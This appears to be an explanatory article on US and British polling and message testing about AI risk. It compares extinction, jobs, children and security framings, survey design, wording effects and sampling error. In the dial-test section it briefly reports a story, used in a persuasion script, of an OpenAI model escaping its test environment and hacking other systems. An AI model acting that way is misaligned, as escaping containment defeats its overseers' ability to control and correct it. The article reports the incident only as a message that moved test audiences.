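# Polling and message testing on AI risk: extinction, jobs, children and security framings

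## How polls and message tests measure opinion about AI

Since 2023 pollsters, academics and campaign groups, mostly in the United States and Britain, have asked the public about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) and what governments should do about them. Much of this work is meant to find out which arguments win support for stricter rules for AI companies. People who want such rules disagree about this. Some warn that AI could kill everyone. Others think such warnings fail to move most people, and that campaigners would do better to talk about jobs, children or national security.

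Social scientists use "framing" to mean presenting an issue by stressing one of its aspects, so that people judge it by that aspect. The model example of extinction framing is a sentence in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (30 May 2023): "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..." The sentence does not explain how AI would cause extinction or what law might prevent it. Its signatories included the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Three days later, Rethink Priorities (2023) was polling American adults on the sentence.

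The rival framings are more concrete. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey for the Institute for Family Studies that tested a jobs message on voters. The message was Senator Josh Hawley's line that AI is "against the working man, his liberty and his worth", shown without his name. The survey also included a typical message about children, that Congress should make AI companies legally liable when their products harm children. Lost jobs and harmed children are proximate harms, meaning that they are happening now or that people can easily picture them happening to themselves. Security framings concern weapons, cyberattacks or China. One question in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) includes the argument that export controls would "prevent adversaries from using American technology against us".

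The security framing is awkward because fear of China can be a reason either to have rules for AI or to have none. Toscano and Stone also tested a quotation from David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, who wanted to "help our companies win" by removing red tape.

### Six research designs

An opinion poll puts the same questions to a sample of people and then weights the answers so that groups such as graduates count for no more than their share of the population. The result is the share of people who choose each answer to a particular wording. If the pollster keeps the wording fixed, repeated polls also show change over time. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were mainly concerned was 38% in December 2022, 52% in early August 2023 and 52% again in June 2026. A poll can't identify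 the cause of a jump like the one between December 2022 and August 2023. In those eight months, ChatGPT spread, the extinction statement came out and newspapers ran many stories about both.

A forced choice makes respondents pick one of two stated positions. This is closer to how politics works, since a real policy always competes with an alternative, but the result depends on the alternative offered, so no single result measures overall support for a policy. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, 57% preferred a ban on local data centres to data centres with no AI rules, but only 38% preferred the ban to data centres with safeguards.

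The question format may also affect how divided the parties look. A Fox News (2026) poll from May made people choose whether the United States should coordinate with other countries or act independently. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, and six in ten Republicans chose independence. A month later, the AI Policy Institute asked voters whether they supported working with other countries on shared AI safety standards, and 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans did. The two questions also differ in substance, so the smaller partisan gap in the second poll can't be attributed to format alone.

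When people rate a list of worthy-sounding messages, they often rate nearly all of them highly. Maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff) avoids this by making people choose between them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and asked 1,063 Americans which would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set, so each message came up about three times per person.

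The scores from such an exercise are relative. Zero means that people picked a message as best about as often as they picked it as worst. The test has no group that saw no message, so it can't show whether the top-scoring message persuades anyone or whether the lowest-scoring one fails to. Respondents are also guessing what would persuade them, and they may not be good at that. Each theme is represented by only three sentences. The mental health theme scored badly largely because of one sentence, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. Trippenbach and colleagues report that the theme would have averaged zero without it.

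In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to a speech or script, so researchers can see how they react to each phrase. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests, in July and August 2026, with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, and conservatives were unmoved. The second replaced those warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engagious credits the story with a "sizable persuasive effect".

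That may well be right, but the script changed in other ways too (a line about AI making people dumber was replaced by one about AI being dehumanising), and no comparison group heard the new script without the story. Dial tests are no good for measuring how much a message persuades people, but they are good for finding weak lines and for hearing objections in people's own words, such as one woman's question about who was regulating the regulators.

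A survey experiment tests whether a message changes opinion by assigning people at random to different messages, so that the groups differ only by chance and by what they read. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three such experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. If the first group rates a danger higher than the control group does, by more than chance would produce, the headlines caused the difference. The design can't show whether the effect would last or survive an opponent's reply. Participants also read the headlines because researchers present them, while people at home may scroll past them.

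All of these methods record what people say. Researchers can also observe behaviour, such as signing a real petition, giving money, attending a protest or searching online. Trippenbach and colleagues compared Google searches for "AI extinction" with searches for "AI suicide", but conceded that search data are volatile and may not predict sustained action. Raw counts, like polls, are also hard to interpret because many things happen at once and any of them could be the cause. The most informative design therefore combines random assignment with a count of who acts. Hoes and Gilardi included signing a petition among the 19 outcomes in their studies. Even then, signing takes a few seconds and is a much smaller step than changing one's vote.

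### Concern, likelihood, support, salience and action

"Public concern about AI" is at least five different quantities, though campaigners tend to speak of it as one. A person can score high on one and low on another.

Pew's 52% figure measures how concerned people feel. The same June 2026 survey also measured what people think is likely, and 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. People may expect an outcome without worrying about it, as a comfortable pensioner might with job losses, or worry about something they think quite unlikely, as a parent might about a chatbot harming their child. Even specialists' questions can mix likelihood with other judgments. Hoes and Gilardi's first study asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various harms, and they later decided that the answers might be mixing likelihood with impact. Their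 later studies asked separately how likely an outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened.

Policy support means favouring a particular rule, such as mandatory safety testing, which checks an AI model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release. Respondents can express it without giving anything up. Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with other issues, so respondents have to choose some issues over others. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) asks voters to choose the biggest issue facing the country from 16 options in random order, and then the second biggest.

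Many people may think an AI risk is likely while few treat it as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument. In it, 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but left AI out of their top two, which is more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction. Voters may be using "likely" loosely, or extinction may feel remote compared with immediate concerns such as rent, which would make this combination less strange. Jain roughly favors the second explanation, that the danger stays theoretical until people see the effects in their own lives.

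Willingness to act is what people say they would do. The forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a March 2026 trial in which Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, measured it among 3,467 British adults. People can be willing to act without fearing extinction. For example, a union member who thinks killer AI is nonsense might still march against automation. Willingness also does not guarantee mobilisation, which means acting on an opinion by signing, protesting or voting. Toscano and Stone asked people whether a candidate's stance on AI would change their vote, and advised taking the answers "with a grain of salt".

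### Agreement bias and interested sponsors

Small changes in wording can change poll answers substantially. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from January 2003, when 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule. When the question added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties, only 43% were in favour. Like the first Iraq question, a question about AI rules that mentions only what the rules would prevent leaves out the possible drawbacks.

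Agreement bias, also called acquiescence bias, makes this worse. Some respondents tend to agree with any statement a pollster reads them, and Pew Research Center notes that less educated and less informed people do so more. It recommends offering a choice between two statements instead. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* documents the problem in research on false beliefs. Polls on how to govern advanced AI models are likely to show a good deal of agreement bias too, because few people have had reason to form a view on the subject.

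The AI Policy Institute's June poll included both agree-or-disagree items and questions that gave an argument on each side. In one agree-or-disagree item, 84% of respondents agreed with a statement that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should ensure the risk is addressed. Someone who doubts the first part but doesn't mind Congress looking into it has no good answer. Agreement ranged from 82% to 86% on the three agree-or-disagree items about controlling AI, while support ranged from 55% to 71% on the questions that gave both sides. Not all of that difference is bias, because the policies differ too, and an off switch is easier to like than a government review process. But because the 86% for off switches and the 59% for testing come from different kinds of question, they don't show that off switches are 27 points more popular.

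Campaign groups commission many of these surveys and hope for a particular answer. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), a release about battleground voters, includes a quotation that voters "want lawmakers to act". The Institute for Family Studies had publicly opposed federal moves to block state AI laws before it polled on them. Message tests also come from such groups. In Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the group's director sought $52,750 for experiments on which messages work.

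A sponsor can get a helpful result honestly by choosing which policies to ask about, which objection to print beside each one and which findings to put in the headline. Engagious tested a techno-optimist script against its pro-safety one and reported that the optimists' arguments were weak, but an AI company would presumably have written a stronger techno-optimist script. Companies and investors have the opposite interest, and their polls could just as honestly make regulation look unpopular by leading with red tape and China.

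Sponsors do defend their polls. Toscano and Stone say they worded everything as neutrally as possible, and point to respondents who complained that the survey favoured the AI industry. This is weak evidence, since people who write angry comments at the end of a survey are not a random sample of respondents. The AI Policy Institute publishes every question in full, which is a much better defence because readers can then discount the loaded items themselves.

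### A worked example of sampling error

Even a well-worded poll can be off by chance, because the pollster asks only some people. The margin of error measures how far a result is likely to fall from the figure for the whole population from this cause alone. At the usual 95% confidence level, about 95 polls in 100 should land within the margin.

The June poll of 1,007 voters states a margin of 4.2 percentage points. For a simple random sample of that size, the margin on a result near 50% would be

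1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,007) = 3.09 points.

Weighting accounts for the difference between the poll's margin of error, 4.2 points, and the 3.09 points expected from a simple random sample of the same size. If too few young men answer, the pollster gives more weight to those who did, so the result depends more heavily on fewer people. This increases the variance by a factor called the design effect. Here it is (4.2 / 3.09)², or about 1.85, so the 1,007 voters provide as much information as a simple random sample of about 545.

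Now take the parties. On whether the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed. Each party makes up about a third of the sample, some 350 Democrats and 340 Republicans. If weighting costs each group as much as it costs the whole, they are worth about 190 and 185 people. The margin on the difference between them is then

1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12 / 190 + 0.83 × 0.17 / 185) = 7.1 points.

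Large majorities of both parties clearly like the idea. The poll found Democrats five points keener than Republicans, but the true gap could be anything from Republicans being two points keener to Democrats being twelve points keener. The AI Policy Institute's report heads this part of its findings "Partisan differences are negligible". They may be, but the poll is too small to distinguish a small gap from none, or from a moderately large one. A poll would need about 2,000 respondents for a five-point gap to reach the edge of the margin of error.

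The widest gap in the report, 11 points on export controls, is slightly larger than its margin of error of about 9.5 points. But it is also the largest of 15 such comparisons, so it is the one most likely to reflect chance. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains that margins are larger for subgroups, and larger still for differences.

A wider margin of error may mean only that a pollster has reported its error more fully. Langer Research, a polling firm, notes that many published polls leave out the design effect and so understate their error. The Fox News poll of 1,002 voters has a stated margin of 3 points, about what simple random sampling alone would give. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) includes the design effect, reporting a value of 1.68 and a margin of 3.5 points for 1,330 adults. The largest loss of precision is in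 *AI Principles* (2026), a poll on a campaign's website, where a margin of 4.7 points for 1,004 voters implies an effective sample of about 435.

Annenberg also drew its respondents from a probability-based panel, whose members are recruited by random selection. The AI Policy Institute used opt-in web panels, whose members volunteer, and PBS's *Your guide to understanding polls* warns that volunteers may not resemble the population at all. The Institute replies that in 2023 it paid the pollster YouGov to repeat some of its questions word for word and that the results closely matched. This offers some reassurance about the Institute's panels, but YouGov's panel also consists of volunteers, and repeating the same questions can't show whether their wording affected the answers.

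## Polls on regulation and safety testing, 2023 to 2026

Most Americans told pollsters they wanted AI regulated before most of them had thought much about it. On 14 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out, the think tank Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 adults. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) estimated that 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines, with 21% against and 9% unsure. In the same poll, 72% said they worried little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects.

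Other polls from those months found very different levels of support for much the same idea. Monmouth University asked a nearly identical FDA question in January 2023 and found 55% in favour and 41% against. A Harris poll for MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, found 82% support for government regulation in November 2022. Most of the spread probably comes from differences in wording, answer options and samples. News about AI may have moved opinion a little, but it could hardly have moved support from 82% to 55% and then to 70% within five months.

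Rethink Priorities also asked about a pause on certain kinds of AI research, which an open letter from technology leaders had just demanded. Support was 51%, with 25% opposed, 20% neutral and 4% unsure. YouGov had recently asked three versions of the question and found 58% to 61% in favour. Elsey and Moss suggest that their figure was lower because they had toned down the wording. One YouGov version said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, whereas the Rethink Priorities version said "some" had and added that others disagreed. The wording may explain part of the difference, but one of the YouGov versions also included a short opposing statement, and 60% still supported the pause.

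Elsey and Moss called their results preliminary and were concerned about "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot because a pollster has asked. Their concern was reasonable, since 72% of the public barely worried about the subject.

### Opinion in 2026

In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, and 65% said too little. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds a second wave from June and July, in which 68% said too little, a rise within the margin of error. In each wave, 8% said too much. AI had also become more familiar, and by the summer three-quarters of respondents had heard at least a moderate amount about it.

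People who choose "too little" may want very different policies, from labels on fake videos to shutting down the AI companies.

In May, Fox News asked registered voters how urgent it was for the federal government to address AI regulation. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that 40% said extremely urgent and another 37% said very urgent. Asked what regulation should put first, 80% chose protecting the public interest and 19% chose promoting innovation. Fox drew its sample at random from a national voter file and hired a Democratic and a Republican firm to run the poll jointly. Neither Fox nor Annenberg has a campaign group's obvious stake in the answer, so campaigners' choice of questions doesn't explain the broad majority for more regulation.

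The polls give different results for young people. In the Fox poll, 69% of voters under 30 called regulation urgent, against 84% of those aged 65 and over. In Annenberg's summer wave, 74% of adults under 30 said the government had done too little, the highest share of any age group. Annenberg interviewed only 213 adults under 30, so their lead over other age groups may not be real, but nothing in its figures suggests that they want government action least.

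Polls from the autumn of 2026 found the same general pattern as those from the spring. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 91% of adults thought it very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. In the same poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% of adults said that AI was developing too fast, 27% that the pace was about right and 8% that it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

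Majorities already said AI was moving too fast before the summer's news, so the autumn figure isn't a sudden reaction to it. YouGov (2026) found that 71% held this view in early May, and in a Fox News poll from early in the year, six in ten said the use of AI was moving too fast.

### Eight wordings in one poll

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey is the most detailed of these polls and shows the effects of wording most clearly. The Institute designed the questionnaire itself. The survey's best-known result is that 78% of respondents preferred mandatory standards for advanced AI to no regulation, which 8% chose.

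The two options in that question were not equally attractive. The first would impose no regulatory requirements on AI systems and leave users with all responsibility for illegal activity. The second would require companies to build in guardrails against extreme risks, including the use of AI to make bioweapons and AI "evading human control". The question mentioned no benefit of leaving AI unregulated, such as faster medical research or lower prices, and no drawback of the guardrails. The AI Policy Institute writes that its central questions "presented regulation with the counterargument attached", which is true of many of its questions but not of this one.

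The survey asked about federal oversight in eight ways. In five, voters chose between two approaches, and in the other three they read arguments for and against a single proposal before supporting or opposing it.

| Oversight option | Alternative | For oversight | For the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory guardrails | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Bill requiring companies to run safety tests before release | Oppose | 71% | 13% |
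| Government focus on safety review | Government focus on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, likened to drug approval | Light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
| Required government review | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Formal review process, created by executive order | Oppose | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Government experts test models for security risks | Oppose | 59% | 23% |

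The range from 59% to 78% reflects differences among the eight policies as well as their wording, though the Institute attributes it to wording. Of the two testing proposals, the one with 71% support would legally require companies to run the tests. In the one with 59%, government experts would run them, and critics warn of too much government influence over private companies. Voters could reasonably prefer the first proposal. The two also differ in their supporting arguments, and only the second describes something the government was already doing, so the poll can't show which difference caused the 12-point gap.

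It is also unclear which respondents answered which questions. The Institute's report says that it used split samples, in which different people see different wordings, but its published toplines mark no subsample for any of the eight questions. If everyone answered all eight in a row, some people may have stuck to their first answer to be consistent, which would make support look steadier across wordings than it is.

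Support is higher in polls that mention no drawbacks. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of 1,690 adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% supported giving the federal government power to block a risky one. The *AI Polling Memo* (2026) from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, cites a 2025 Gallup survey in which 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. Support drops to around two-thirds when a question names a particular kind of government review, includes an argument against it and offers a "not sure" option.

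A nine-point difference between two polls can come entirely from how they handle undecided respondents. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reports a May poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, in which 71% of Republican voters wanted mandatory testing of AI models, 17% wanted voluntary testing and 12% wanted no testing before release. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 62% of Republicans preferred required review, 24% preferred voluntary review and 14% were unsure. The first poll's figures add up to 100% without an unsure group. Excluding unsure Republicans from the second poll raises support for required review to 62 / (62 + 24), or 72%, almost the same as in the first. Both sponsors favour regulation, so this agreement isn't independent confirmation.

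### Bans and pauses

Support for a ban on more powerful AI depends far more on the alternative offered than support for standards does. The AI Policy Institute asked about a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's, which would last until research showed that such systems would be safe. Against no regulation, the ban won by 63% to 17%. Against mandatory guardrails, it lost by 66% to 21%. Assuming that everyone who chose the ban over guardrails also chose it over no regulation, about two-thirds of those who prefer the ban to no regulation would rather have guardrails.

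Three months later, a ban looked popular again. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports a September poll about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. News over the summer may have raised support, but 68% is only slightly higher than the 63% who had already preferred a ban to nothing in June.

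| Poll | Proposal | Rival option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsey and Moss, April 2023 | Pause on some AI research | None | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show they control it | None | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
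| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban | Mandatory guardrails | 21% ban, 66% guardrails |
| Common Dreams, September 2026 | Sanders and Casar's bill | None | 68% support |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated | Slowing down, or one of two other options | 30% stop, 47% slow down |

The second and fourth rows come from the same voters on the same two days. More than four in five agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can control it, but only about one in five chose a ban on stronger AI until research shows it to be safe. The proposals differ, since a system can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than people. But both forbid something until someone proves it safe, so this difference is unlikely to explain a 61-point gap. Voters could agree with the first proposal without giving up anything,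 whereas they had to give up guardrails to choose the second.

Campaigners for a ban and AI company lobbyists can both cite accurate figures, since voter support can be truthfully reported as over 60% or as only 21%. The higher figure is the relevant one if Congress would otherwise keep the status quo, but if it is also considering a testing bill, a ban is probably a minority position. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

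Polling on data centres, the buildings that house the computers that run AI, gave a different result. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for a local ban fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a data centre with AI guardrails, which 47% accepted. The ban was worded identically both times, so only the change in the alternative can have caused the fall.

The AI Policy Institute concludes that voters most clearly oppose "data centers without rules", but two-thirds of the people who would ban a data centre with no AI rules would also ban one with them. By the same calculation, only one-third of those who would ban more powerful AI without rules would still ban it with them. The proposed rules covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and retraining for workers, but not electricity bills, water or noise. People who object to a data centre on those grounds have no reason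 to accept it because of a rule about bioweapons.

The Institute's report also says that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans accept a local data centre with guardrails, but the question's only other option was a data centre without them. When voters could also choose no data centre, 44% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose the regulated one, with Democrats split evenly between that and none.

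The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about new data centres without mentioning AI rules. Opposition rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July, and strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%. Some of the local protests against data centres took place in the same months. Annenberg found a similar rise among the 1,241 people it interviewed in both waves, so a change in who took the survey can't explain it. A promise of AI guardrails might persuade some opponents, but it would have to offset a large rise in opposition.

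### State laws and distrust of the federal government

Full preemption, in which a federal law stops states from making their own AI rules, was the least popular proposal in the AI Policy Institute's poll. Only 16% said states should not be allowed to regulate AI, while 50% would let them do so until Congress passes federal legislation and 20% would let them do so without that limit. Even among Republicans, only 20% wanted to bar states from regulating.

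The AI Policy Institute adds the last two groups and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. A supporter of preemption could just as correctly add the first two and report that 66% would have states give way once Congress acts. The middle option doesn't specify what Congress would have to pass, and the half of voters who chose it might well feel differently about a strong federal law than about one with no substance, written to override state laws. The poll does show that hardly anyone wants to stop the states first and legislate later, if at all.

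This fits Annenberg's finding in the spring that 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI and only 15% wanted state governments to. A third weren't sure, a much higher share than were unsure whether the government had done enough. People seem to have firmer views on whether someone should regulate AI than on who should do it.

Americans also doubt that the federal government can regulate AI properly. In the Fox News poll from early 2026, 63% lacked faith in its ability to do so, a figure that has hardly changed since 2023. University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact* gives a similar figure, 67%, from Pew's 2026 survey. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Verasight's poll, 43% thought rules drafted by the industry would mainly benefit the companies, and 9% thought they would mainly protect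 the public.

Despite their distrust of the companies, many people still want them to help regulate AI. In the Fox poll from May, 54% said the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI, and 51% said the same of the federal government. Respondents could choose both. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose one, 62% preferred government-led standards and 24% preferred company-led standards.

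### Do people agree with any safeguard?

A sceptic could accept these figures but attribute them largely to agreement bias. On this view, people who have never thought about AI regulation will approve of any measure with "safety" in its name, and will stop approving once someone explains the drawbacks.

The forced-choice questions partly address the concern that voters simply say yes to anything protective, because they offer no single statement to agree with. Required review still beat voluntary review by nearly three to one. If voters did favor anything protective, the strictest option, a ban on more powerful AI, should have beaten guardrails, but it lost by 45 points.

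However, wording can still influence people's answers in a forced choice. The June poll used labels such as "Safety review" and "Light-touch oversight" and had no version with duller ones. People who know little about a subject may also choose whatever sounds moderate. AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* reports another poll with four approaches, ranging from pausing the technology to letting companies develop it freely. Mandated safety standards, with a government board to approve new models, got 80%. The public may want that approach, or it may be drawn to an option between two extremes.

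A simple way to test whether poll respondents are making up opinions is to let them say they have none. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports a February 2026 poll in which respondents could answer "not sure", and 16% did. In the AP-NORC poll, the three opinions on AI's pace add up to 99%, so almost nobody was undecided. If many people say "too fast" only because they have no real view, Pew should have found far fewer people saying it. It found 63%, against AP-NORC's 64%. Pew's shares were smaller for "about right" (19% against 27%) and "too slow" (2% against 8%). The polls are eight months apart, so the match may be partly luck, but people without a view don't seem to default to "too fast".

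Repeated interviews also help identify invented answers, because people who make up an answer in March will often make up a different one in July. Annenberg correlated each person's answers across its two waves, on a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent answers and 0 means no relation between them. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for local data centres. It was 0.66 for how often people used AI, a factual question whose answer can change between waves. So views on AI's national impact were about as stable as people's reports of their own AI use. Annenberg didn't publish the correlation for its question on regulation.

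A survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation answers the sceptic most thoroughly, because it gave people the drawbacks before asking their opinion. It covered 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025, and *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains the full questionnaire. Respondents read a briefing on AI, then a proposal to require tests of any new AI program that makes important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical cover. The government or an approved independent body would check each program for security, unfair bias and compliance with the law, and a program that failed could not go into general use.

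They then read ten arguments, alternately for and against, and rated how convincing each one was. Experts from both sides had reviewed the text. One opposing argument was that testing would raise costs for consumers and hold back useful inventions, and another was that officials would slip their own political values into the tests. The last argument respondents read was against the proposal. They then gave their verdict, with 79% in favour and 20% opposed.

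Each of the five arguments against testing convinced between 59% and 69% of respondents, while the arguments in favour convinced between 77% and 84%. In the first pair, 83% found the argument in favour convincing and 60% the argument against, so at least 43% must have found both convincing (83 + 60 − 100). Survey respondents are generous to whatever they read, but these respondents were more generous to the arguments for testing. Between 33% and 47% found each argument for testing "very convincing", compared with between 19% and 25% for each argument against.

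The breakdown by education also counts against the sceptic. Less educated people are more prone to agreement bias, so if that bias had produced the majority, support should have been highest among them. Instead it was 75% among people with a high school education or less and 93% among those with postgraduate degrees. Similarly, independents had heard less about AI than supporters of either party, and they were less favourable, at 63%. Graduates might favour testing for other reasons, which could hide some agreement bias among less educated people. Still, if support came mainly from people who hadn't thought about the issue, we would expect the opposite pattern.

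Some of the 79% in favour supported the proposal only weakly. Respondents also rated it from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable". Only 70% gave it a 6 or more, so at least nine percentage points of that support came from people who found it tolerable at best. Support has changed little, though. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the result with a 2024 survey, in which 81% were in favour. Support for letting the government audit programs already in use went from 77% to 78%.

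The Maryland survey has several limitations. Respondents gave no verdict before reading the arguments, so the survey can't show how many changed their minds. The proposal concerned software that makes decisions about loans and benefits, and people can picture an unfair refusal much more easily than the failure of a frontier model, the industry's term for its most advanced systems. People who volunteer for a 20-minute survey on AI policy may be unusually tolerant of regulation. Reading five calm objections is also very different from seeing months of advertising while party leaders take sides.

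None of these polls asks people to give up much for the rules they want. Several include a tradeoff by asking about rules "even if" they slow AI down, but for the 64% who think AI is developing too fast, slower development is another reason to say yes. A harder test would ask whether people still want mandatory testing if it raises prices or delays a medical tool they hope to use.

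## What people say when asked about extinction

Most people who want rules for AI don't expect it to wipe out humanity. The number of people who expect or worry about extinction depends heavily on how pollsters ask. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to *Poll* (2023), a summary by the radio station WIOD. When Rethink Priorities asked American adults in April 2023 to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction from several candidates, an estimated 4% picked AI.

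The two results are consistent. When a question uses "could someday", people only have to judge whether something is possible, and a sensible person can say yes for AI, asteroids and nuclear war. When a question allows just one answer, anyone who thinks nuclear war is more likely has to leave AI out, however dangerous they think it is.

### Agreeing that extinction is a priority

In early June 2023, Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement and 26% disagreed. The statement says that AI poses a risk of extinction, that reducing this risk should be a global priority, and that it belongs alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People who accept the risk could still disagree with the statement because they reject the comparison, and others could agree because they think even a tiny chance of extinction deserves attention.

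Rethink Priorities put the statement to a new sample and asked for reasons. About 31% disagreed this time. Of those, 36% said other problems mattered more, often naming climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Another 23% said AI would not cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet. Smaller groups thought people would always control AI (9%) or pointed to its benefits (9%). Only 3% called the idea science fiction.

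Outright disbelief was a fairly rare objection. About 7% of the whole sample (23% of 31%) volunteered it, although others may have shared it but written something else. One person who disagreed with the statement still wrote that AI "does need to be controlled, like nuclear weapons", which is close to what the statement says.

Among people who disagreed, 43% of younger people said that other problems mattered more, compared with 28% of older people. Rethink Priorities found this while exploring the data and wanted a larger study to confirm the result. It also warned that people may not know why they disagree and may invent a respectable reason when asked.

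The "not yet" answers are harder to interpret. Many respondents seem to have thought that AI's present limits settled the matter, and that they didn't need to explain why the danger couldn't arrive later or why there would be time to deal with it. Some may have had good reasons that they didn't type. But anyone who disagreed in 2023 because AI wasn't yet capable enough could since have changed their mind by the same reasoning.

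### Worry, and how it has changed since 2023

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults said they were very or somewhat concerned. The share was 43% that November, according to YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), and had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024, according to the marketing publication MarketingProfs. It then rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June (YouGov, 2025), and was 45% in a poll that ended on 2 April 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

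The polls since late 2024 with available sample sizes had about 1,100 respondents each, so the difference between any two of them has a margin of error of roughly 5.5 points. The nine-point rise from late 2024 to spring 2026 and the ten-point fall before it are both larger than that, so concern about extinction does seem to have dipped and recovered. It is no higher now than it was in April 2023, despite three years of rapid progress in AI.

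It is less clear exactly what has recovered. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people could take YouGov's question to be about how likely extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand might still say "very concerned" because it would be the end of the human race. Rethink Priorities therefore asked how much people worried in their daily lives about any negative effects of AI. It estimated that 21% worried a fair amount and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more, so daily worry about extinction in particular must be rarer still.

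In the same data, people who expected AI to do more harm than good tended to worry more, and this link was stronger than the one between worry and expecting extinction. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may find harms such as job loss easier to imagine than extinction. Its other explanation is that answers to a general question about harm reflect every complaint people have about AI.

In YouGov's 2026 poll, 18% of respondents were very concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 63% for deepfakes, 57% for a decline in human oversight of decisions and 45% for the replacement of human jobs. Extinction ranked last of the 16 dangers listed. The next lowest was AI reinforcing society's biases, at 37%, twice the figure for extinction.

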